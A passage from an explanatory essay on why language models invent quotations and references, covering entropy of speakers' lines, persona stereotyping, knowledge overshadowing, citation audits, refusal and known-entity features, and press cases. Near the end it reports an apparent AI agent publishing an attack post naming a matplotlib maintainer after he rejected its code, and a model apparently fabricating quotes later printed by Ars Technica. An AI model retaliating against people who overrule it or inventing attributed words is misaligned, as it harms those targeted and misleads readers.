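Some speakers' statements vary much more than others'. The usual measure of this variation is entropy, H = −Σ p(x | s, c) log₂ p(x | s, c), which is low when a few statements have most of the probability and high when many are about equally likely.

A politician with three stock lines on a subject, used with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is an example of a predictable actor. The entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3 bits, compared with log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for an unpredictable speaker with 1,000 equally likely lines.

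Suppose each speaker said one of their lines, and a model with no record of which one draws a line from that speaker's distribution. The model's line will match the politician's with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, but will match the other speaker's only once in 1,000 tries. So a model that fills gaps this way will often be right about predictable speakers. When it is wrong about the politician, it still produces a line that the politician really uses, so a reader has little reason to doubt it.

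The entropy depends on whether lines with the same meaning but different wording count as the same line. Kara Swisher's general position on AI may be easy to guess, but she could word it in many ways, so the entropy is much higher for her exact words than for her position.

The way programs choose tokens can narrow the range further. Many applications run a model at a low *temperature*, a setting that favours the most probable options. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If we apply this to the politician's whole lines (in reality it works on tokens), 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls to about 0.9 bits, and a line that the politician uses one time in ten appears about one time in fifty.

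Gap-filling therefore almost never produces reversals, concessions or surprises, which are the statements a reader would learn most from. A statement with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so the senator's usual line carries about 0.7 bits, while a change of mind with a probability of 1% carries 6.6.

Surprising statements often get more coverage, so a model is more likely to have stored them, and a high r would then make up for a low p. But coverage does not always preserve the exact words. Far more people can recite George H. W. Bush's 1988 promise, "Read my lips: no new taxes", than the written statement of June 1990 in which he accepted "tax revenue increases".

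### Expecting something of a person and of a group

If the model knows little about the speaker, it may infer only a group g from her name, such as her party or profession, and it will in effect draw from p(x | g, c). Consider an environmental campaigner who has argued for nuclear power for years. A model that has learned a lot from her articles will give her a pro-nuclear line, but one that has learned only her job will probably give her an anti-nuclear one. She may have said neither, but the pro-nuclear line is based on evidence about her, while the anti-nuclear line is a stereotype that would fool only people who don't know her work.

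Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents have studied this problem for some years. *Shachi* (2025) describes an early test, CoMPosT, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. The test counts a simulation as a caricature if it scores high on both individuation, which measures whether the simulated person differs recognisably from the model's default, and exaggeration, which measures how strongly the simulation amplifies the features associated with the person and topic.

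Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration against real people. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and had the models answer as those people. In the American survey, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in respondents' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

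The set-up probably explains part of this. A model that is given only someone's demographics, and always gives the most likely answer for that group, will make the group look decisive even if its estimates of the group averages are right. But that does not easily explain why the models would have pointed a marketing team to the wrong group in half of the American cases.

More information about a person should help a model answer as they would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of real people by giving a model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale, so even random answers score fairly well.

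| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, so the twins captured a little about how individuals differ. The twins were also too alike, with answers that varied less than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

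Other work has found the same flattening. In a number-choosing task that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) discusses, a model reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but picked less popular numbers much less often than people did. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares free associations from people and from models given an instruction such as "You are a Republican". People's answers varied widely within a group and overlapped with those of other groups, while the models' answers formed tight, separate clusters. The models had only the group label to go on, so some uniformity is to be expected. But a richer description can still lead to caricature. In the simulated social networks of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), the main cause of polarisation was the instructions describing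 each persona, not just the demographic labels.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which surveys research on simulating people with language models, cites evidence that a model playing a member of a group sounds more like what outsiders expect than like the group's actual members. The invented quotations attributed to Lisa Feldman Barrett in Steven Rosenbaum's book fit this pattern.

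*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) looks at free text, which is closer to quotation. Human writers named more people, places and organisations in their stories than any of the twins did. Giving an English-language twin more information made its stories closer in meaning to the human ones but did not restore the individual style. The mirror passage attributed to Swisher had the same weakness.

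These studies simulate private individuals or whole groups, and most of these people are presumably absent from a model's training data. Swisher appears there often, so a model's predictions about her may well reflect her rather than technology journalists in general. The results apply most directly to people with little public record, such as a staff expert at a campaign group, for whom the training data may include only an employer.

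### When a common fact crowds out a rare one

A model can also give the typical answer even when its training data contained the right one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a common fact displaces a rarer fact that shares most of its wording. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" influenced its answer more than "singer" did. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it answered "Kaplan", whose paper on scaling laws is better known.

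The formal set-up has two sets of training statements, a popular set A with m statements and a rare set B with n. All of them share a string of tokens, and each also has a distinctive part. Prompts from A have the answer Yₐ, and prompts from B have the answer Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt from B gets the answer Yₐ. The relative hallucination rate is

R = p(Yₐ | prompt from B) / p(Yₐ | prompt from A).

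Dividing by the model's success on A allows for how well it learned the popular answer in the first place.

Zhang and colleagues varied relative popularity, relative length and model size. Relative popularity is P = m/n. Relative length, L, is the combined length of the shared and distinctive parts divided by the length of the distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is the only distinctive token and the other six are shared, so L is 7. Model size, S, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

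They then trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens. This let them count every statement exactly, and it ruled out false training data as the cause of the errors. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and the models from 160 million parameters to 13 billion. In each experiment they changed one quantity and held the others fixed, and the results followed three relations:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c),

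where the Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript c are constants. Multiplying P by ten therefore adds the same amount to the error rate whether P starts at 2 or at 10. The error rate also rises when the distinctive part is a smaller share of the prompt, and when the model is larger. The team used the fitted relations to predict errors in models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, and the predictions were off by 8.0% on average.

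One of their tests, which is close to quotation, is to have a model finish a proverb with an unusual word, for instance to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". Llama-2-7b-chat did this in only 28.8% of cases. The researchers then removed tokens from the prompt and compared the predictions with and without them, to find the part that had too little influence. When they favoured the words that this part made more probable, the score rose to 41.9%. So the instruction had affected the model's predictions to some extent, but not enough to outweigh the familiar ending.

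This could happen to the senator. If a hundred articles in the training data report her opposition to tax rises and one reports her support for the new bill, P is 100. L is also high if a long question about her, the Senate and taxes mentions the bill only by a short name. Both values push the model towards her old position.

But we can't use the relations to predict how often a model will misquote the senator. Zhang and colleagues counted statements that had a single fixed answer, whereas a senator can express her opposition in many ways. They describe measuring the popularity of imprecise real-world knowledge as an open problem. Overshadowing also requires the rarer statement to be in the training data, so it can't occur if the model never saw the senator's announcement. And the relations can't hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

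The relation with size is the least certain of the three. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar data and measured overshadowing after each pass through the data. It began and ended earlier in the larger models. Once a model had learned the common pattern, the rare statements accounted for a growing share of its remaining errors, and further training corrected them. So a larger model may look worse or better depending on when in training it is tested. This recovery took repeated passes through the data, and a real model may see a minor news story only a few times, so it might never correct its errors about that story.

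### Popular wrong answers

If models fill gaps with typical material, their wrong answers should tend to be familiar ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and counted how many Wikipedia articles mention it together with the subject of the question.

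Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT were more popular than the right answer, depending on the type of question. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director.

The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If fame played no role, a wrong answer would still be more famous than the right one about half the time. For films, the typical wrong director was much less famous than the right one, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

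The pattern is clear in the basketball questions, where the median wrong birthplace had 186 language editions and the median right one had 75. ChatGPT also repeated a small number of cities in its wrong answers, giving only about 13 different answers for every 100 errors, compared with 79 for films. It had the least information about the basketball players, and it seems to have answered with cities a player might plausibly come from. This is close to a draw from p(x | g, c), where g is basketball players in general.

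For films and songs, the models also tended to give a wrong answer a higher probability if it often appeared with the subject of the question. Ni and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that they had to estimate popularity from Wikipedia because they could not see the training data.

Their questions ask for a name or a place, so they are more like "Who said this?" than "What did she say?" A tendency to favour famous names might explain why ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with his economy minister's phrase, though ChatGPT may instead have misread its source.

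### Invented references

Invented references can closely resemble invented quotations, since many of them credit a real author with a fitting title that the author never wrote. Researchers can count invented references because databases list most academic papers, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a senator has said.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from ChatGPT and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 did not exist, but these rates are now out of date. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) audited ten models from seven companies. The models produced 69,557 references in four fields without web access, and Naser searched for each one in three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

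Many of these references were distorted rather than invented. When Naser accepted looser matches, the range fell to 9.3%–23.8%. Of all the references without a confirmed match, 58.3% were probably real papers with some wrong details, 31% were more heavily corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. The audit left out the largest models of its time and predates today's best models, so its rates are a poor guide to either.

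The differences between types of request fit the mixture. A much-discussed paper should have a high r, and a recent or obscure one a low r. Requests for "recent" papers produced unconfirmed references 74.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for "seminal" ones. Both figures exceed most of the models' overall rates, probably because those rates include tasks where the models chose from a list of real papers. The rate of unconfirmed references was 26.6% in language technology and AI, which the web covers heavily, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

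Naser also asked each question three times. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Repetition works as a test here because titles have high entropy, so independent guesses rarely match. It would be a weaker test for the politician with three stock lines, where two independent guesses would agree 46% of the time.

None of the models Naser tested gave references when asked just to explain a topic, but the instructions for that test told them not to cite anything. The result mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction, so Naser's conclusion that models invent references only on request is too strong.

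*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) shows the shift from composition to recall most directly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the results by hand. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often the paper appeared in the training data. On a fitted curve, recall began to replace composition at about 90 citations, and from about 1,250 the model could reproduce whole references almost word for word. These thresholds are approximate because they come from only one model and 100 references.

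A paper had to be much more famous for GPT-4.1 to learn its co-authors and journal than to learn its title and first author. Whether the model got the year right was almost unrelated to the paper's fame (correlation 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was active instead of remembering the paper's year. If so, a single reference can combine a recalled title with a composed year, and r applies to each part of the reference separately. A quotation could likewise combine a famous opening that the speaker did say with an ending that the model wrote.

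Fame did not always prevent errors. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a paper that does not exist. Goodfellow was the lead author of two famous papers on this subject with nearly identical titles, and others have written surveys of it. The model seems to have blended these works. Models may similarly blend the statements of people who have made the same point many times in slightly different words.

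*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written 9,108 real papers. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98%. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt offered no way to abstain, so these figures measure how often the models were wrong when they had to answer, not how often they would volunteer a false name.

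The wrong names were typical in several ways. When a paper had one author, the models named 2.5 people on average, as if a team had written it. The ethnic mix of the invented names closely matched that of real researchers. Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the real ones. But for some groups, the models used a narrower range of names than the real literature does. The survey simulations also had roughly the right averages but too little variety.

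Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. Even for the least cited papers, its accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of those authors unaided. r therefore has to measure recall rather than storage. The three wrong lists came from other papers in the same field, so GPT-4o may have ruled some of them out from a general sense of who works on what. Its score fell when the researchers swapped in a real collaborator of the first author.

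Invented references have also appeared in published papers. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo checked every paper from four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They found no untraceable references in 2021, but in 2025 they found 38, in 13 of 353 papers. Some of these references had reworded versions of real titles. They can't prove that a language model wrote any of the references, but the timing makes it likely.

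In an informal trial, attempts to get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference completely failed, although its references consistently contained wrong authors, extra words in the titles or invalid identifiers. The number of attempts was not reported. If this result holds up, the newer model usually starts from a real paper and makes up only the details it can't recall. A quotation altered in this way would be harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because a search would find a real statement that is almost the same.

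## How a model can recognise a name and not remember the words

A model that lacks a speaker's words can decline to quote them. The mixture in the previous section left this possibility out, so let a be the probability that the model abstains. If x* is all the speaker said on the subject, the model invents a statement with probability

(1 − a) × (1 − r) × (1 − p(x* | s, c)),

because it has to answer, fail to recall the recorded words and fail to guess them.

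Suppose a user wants a quotation from a village councillor who is absent from the training data. If the model abstains 95% of the time and otherwise makes something up, it invents a quotation 5% of the time. For the senator who unexpectedly backed a tax bill, the chance of recalling her words (r) was 0.2 and the chance of guessing them was 1%. If her familiar name lowers the chance of abstaining (a) to 0.1, the model invents a statement 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 71% of the time. For George H. W. Bush's "Read my lips", r is close to 1, so the risk is small again. These numbers are made up and aren't evidence, but they illustrate how the risk could be highest for speakers whose names are familiar enough for the model to answer but whose words it usually can't recall.

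All of this assumes that a familiar name makes a model less likely to abstain. The best-known evidence for this comes from research on the internals of one of Anthropic's models.

### The default refusal circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a replacement for part of the model that uses 30 million *features* in place of neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a kind of reply. The team traced which features strengthen or weaken others and drew a graph of the route from a question to the first word of the answer. They then changed features in the real model to see whether its answer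 changed as the graph predicted.

One of the researchers' questions was about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", since the name of a sport usually follows such words. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the assistant apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

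The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. This group is on by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate it. The name's tokens, together with a general feature for first names, also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, but they have less influence on the first word of the reply, so the model begins to apologise.

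If the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate others that the team labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model answers when recognising a name stops it from refusing.

When the team activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. When the team suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

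Other results fitted less well. Activating the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse, and the team generally had to push features far beyond their natural activity to get interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. The replacement model also copies the original imperfectly. There is good evidence for the circuit on a handful of prompts in one 2024 model, but it remains a hypothesis for other prompts and models.

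### Andrej Karpathy and Josh Batson

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error the model made without interference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that paper, which is among the most famous in deep learning. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

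Batson is one of the study's authors. Both men have written papers, so a true answer existed in each case, but their names differed in familiarity. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. As the team turned down the "known answer" features for Karpathy, the refusal features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Turning up the "known answer" features for Batson made the model invent an answer, and turning them up further strengthened the effect.

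Anthropic's plain-language account describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy error is a little different, and closer to in-character fabrication. The model evidently linked Karpathy with deep learning, because it wrongly credited him with a paper that suited him. His link to ImageNet was real, since he co-authored another much-cited paper about the same image collection, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge".

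Links of this kind may matter more than fame. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether models choose the right scientist over a wrong one. In every model setting, errors were rarer when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the rest. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular institution, award, role or field. Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers are often more popular than right ones, but a popular answer may come up because it is closely associated with the subject rather than because it is famous.

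### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

A separate team had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

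They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a sum of features, only a few of them active at once. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of a known name and of an unknown one:

s = f(known) − f(unknown),

where f is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. A feature with s = 1 is active on every known name and no unknown one. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so that a feature that only recognised films would not win. The best ones worked for all four types and lay in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

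To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team *steered* the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it runs. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and adding the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often than usual. Refusals fell sharply when the team altered the model's weights so that it could no longer add to its internal state in the unknown-name direction. Steering also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player and invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

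The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. Attention heads move information between tokens, and certain heads normally retrieve facts about a name. When the team strengthened this feature, those heads attended less to the name.

The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to tell users when it lacks information. A pretrained model rarely needs to refuse, but it can presumably predict text better if it represents whether it has facts about a name. Because the same directions controlled refusal in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. If they are right, an assistant's tendency to abstain depends partly on a signal that developed for names, and there is no particular reason to expect that signal to detect when the model lacks a quotation.

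Steering can show that a feature is able to change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applies this distinction to these two features. The removal experiment helps with this because it takes something away from the model instead of adding an artificial push. The pushes were large, around twice the usual size of the internal state, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

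Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when the model does answer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best feature reached 0.73, which is too low to rely on for any single answer.

The recognition result also holds in a larger and newer model. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, again in the middle layers. A simple classifier did about as well. Vicentino also tested whether the feature could calibrate the model, so that it would answer when it knew and abstain when it did not, but using the feature induced hallucinations instead.

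### Models that answer by default

Some models do not refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. It got 235 right and 402 wrong, and refused 147. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind mention a year. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

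This model seems to abstain in response to a recent date, but not in response to a gap in its knowledge. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found one that produces the model's usual refusal opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none that marks a made-up answer. Kazei concludes that the model attempts an answer by default, and that a made-up answer is the same attempt without the fact. The search covered one set of features, which captured only about half the variation in the model's internal states, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

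At the stronger settings, steering the model towards refusal made at least 97% of its previously wrong answers begin like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model hedged and then answered. A model may therefore begin cautiously and still invent a quotation.

By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people, describes a similar split between models that often decline when they do not recognise a name and models that always write a confident biography. Kazei suggests that a model's default depends on its training after pretraining.

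A familiar name can't make a model abstain less often if the model never abstains. In the formula, a is already zero, so fame can only help by raising r. The claim that familiar speakers are riskier applies only to models that abstain about strangers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about Batkin and Batson.

### Familiarity comes before facts

A model can recognise a name long before it has reliable facts to go with it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on famous, obscure and made-up athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was just before it answered. This separated famous names from made-up ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. The models' answers about 42 famous athletes were much less impressive:

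| Model size (parameters) | Athletes described correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Strict grading understates what the models knew, because it required five correct answers out of five and penalised answers cut short by a length limit. But many of the failures were real errors. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, a title one would naturally expect of a star. Of 2,520 answers about real and made-up athletes, only two were refusals and one was a hedge.

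Fame makes most answers more accurate. Working with Llama 3 8B, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that it also changes the kind of error that remains. They had the model complete factual statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". When it was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the error depended on something the model had learned about the person. They call these errors *associated* hallucinations. "Chicago" would be one for Obama, who lived there but was born in Honolulu. The researchers sorted the results by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

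| Result | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Other hallucination | 94% | 34% |

The total error rate fell from 95% to 48%, so this model is much more reliable when asked about someone famous. But associated errors became 14 times as common, and they are harder to detect. Detectors that read the model's internal state separated other hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, where the low end is close to chance. It was also much harder to train the model to refuse in these cases.

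Cheang and colleagues explain this by saying that a model's internal states mostly reflect whether it is using what it has learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. An in-character quotation would presumably count as associated, since the model composes it from what it has learned about the speaker. If so, a familiar speaker can be riskier even in a model that never abstains, because although there may be fewer errors overall, more of them will look like genuine recall in the model's internal states.

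### Naming the author of a real quotation

Remembering someone's words is harder than remembering short facts such as birthplaces, sports and paper titles. Berman and colleagues came closer to testing memory for words with AttriBench, a benchmark on which they asked models who wrote genuine quotations. Its main purpose is to compare demographic groups. White men are over-represented among the best-known authors in the collection it draws on, so the team had to separate the effect of fame from the effects of race and gender.

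They measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, on a logarithmic scale. As a check, they counted the names in Dolma, an open collection of text for training models, and the two measures agreed well (correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 on their two datasets). They then matched each author in the smallest demographic group with authors of similar fame in the other groups, and took the same number of quotations from each. One dataset has 7,964 quotations, split equally between Black and white men and women, and the other has 7,656, split equally between Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

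The leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author for about 25% to 27% of quotations in the dataset balanced by race and gender, and for about 21% to 23% in the other dataset. Several of the 11 models stayed below 10% on both. Accuracy rose with an author's fame in every model, and the relationship was strongest in the best ones. A typical author in these datasets has roughly 100,000 Google results, so a person's name can appear widely on the web while models still can't attribute most of their quotations. Among equally famous authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude did about ten percentage points better on quotations from white men than on those from any other group.

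The wording of the question also mattered. When the team asked GPT-5.1 to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, without asking for the author, it named the right author only 13.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% when they asked directly. In these summaries, it named nobody for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. Berman and colleagues accept that leaving out the author is not necessarily a mistake, because the question did not ask for one, but they are concerned about the difference between groups.

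Some models omitted the author even when the prompt included the name. The team repeated the indirect question after adding five quotations with their authors to the prompt, including the one in question. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author only about 4% of the time. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, failed for 15% of quotations by white men and 26% of those by Black women. So a model's failure to name an author does not show that it lacks the name.

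AttriBench tests whether a model can name the source of a genuine quotation, whereas in-character fabrication happens when a model is given a name and makes up the words. A wrong answer on AttriBench is a misattribution, so the score does not directly measure how often a model invents quotations. For example, a model that abstained on every question would score zero without inventing any.

The low scores are still indirect evidence that r is small for most quotations. Choosing among the 2,968 authors in the first dataset takes at most log₂ 2,968, or about 11.5 bits. Reproducing a particular twenty-word quotation takes 40 bits even at two bits per word. A model that cannot identify a quotation's author will probably struggle to produce the quotation from the author's name. The task is easier if any genuine quotation will do, because the model can pick the speaker's most famous line.

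### How many citations it takes

The study by Niimi of 100 references from GPT-4.1 offers a rough idea of how much repetition word-for-word recall needs. Its two thresholds, about 90 and 1,250 citations, look sharper than they are. The lower one is the midpoint of a curve that Niimi fitted to the similarity between the model's references and the real ones. If x is the natural logarithm of a paper's citation count, the curve is

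1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523x)),

which reaches one half at x = 2.360 / 0.523, or about 4.51. That corresponds to roughly 90 citations. The same curve gives 0.24 at 10 citations, 0.80 at 1,250 and 0.92 at 10,000, so recall improves gradually over the whole range. These are similarity scores on a rescaled range, and not probabilities of a correct reference. The 17 wholly invented references had no real paper to compare with, so they did not affect the curve, which probably makes recall look better than it was.

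The upper threshold is just the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, and errors also occur above it. The Switch Transformers paper had 3,143 citations. GPT-4.1 gave its main title correctly but listed only one of its three authors, Noam Shazeer, along with four people who didn't write it.

The prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but the model still filled in wrong details for most of the papers. Niimi describes the required format as effectively ruling out "I don't know", but the model could have given Shazeer's name and stopped. The mistake resembles the Karpathy error on a smaller scale, with a familiar title instead of a familiar person, although nobody examined the model's internal features here.

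Citation counts can't be compared directly with news coverage. A remark that a hundred sites copy from one agency report may appear in the training data many times or hardly at all, depending on how the developer removes duplicates. Still, most remarks by even a prominent person appear in far fewer places than a paper with 1,250 citations.

### Knowing of a person, their views and their words

A model can have three kinds of knowledge relevant to a request such as "What did Kara Swisher write about AI?" It knows *of* Swisher if her name activates features for known entities. It knows her *views* if its estimate of p(x | s, c) resembles how she would talk about AI. It knows her *words* if it can reproduce a passage she wrote, which means r is high for that passage.

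Knowing a speaker's views, as with the environmental campaigner who supports nuclear power, lets a model write something more convincing than a stereotype. It may also give the model even less of a signal that her words are missing, because so much about her is familiar. The model can't derive those words from her name or opinions, but retrieval can supply them from outside.

The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to respond mainly to whether the model recognises a name. Some of its features are labelled "known answer", but Karpathy's name activated several of them even when the model had no correct paper title to give. None of these experiments asked a model for a quotation, so models may still have a separate signal for remembered wording. Researchers could look for one by asking about real and non-existent remarks by the same well-known speaker, on the same subject, and checking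 whether any feature distinguishes them. Recognising the name could not explain such a difference, because the name would be the same in both cases.

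## Invented quotations in journalism, books and news answers

In the mechanism described so far, a model invents a quotation because it has none of the speaker's words to repeat. But in three widely reported cases from 2026, false quotations went into print even though the writer had the real words open or could have looked them up. The cases differ in how the false quotations got in, and so in how much of the error came from a model.

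### Scott Shambaugh in Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which appeared to be an AI agent. The account then published a post attacking him by name, and he described the episode on his blog. On February 13, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story that quoted the blog. According to the story, Shambaugh wrote that "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale", and that even inaccurate content could join "a persistent public record".

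Shambaugh caught the error when he read the story. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that Ars Technica had "some nice quotes" from his post, but that he had never written them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives another example, a sentence not found in his blog which predicts that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars Technica took the story down the same day and apologised on the Sunday. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* confirmed that by the end of the month it had fired Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who had taken responsibility.

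Shambaugh gave one of the two accounts of where the words came from. His blog blocks AI agents from copying its pages, and he guessed that somebody had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotes, and that it had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page. If he is right, the model did much the same as it would for a senator whose speech it had never seen.

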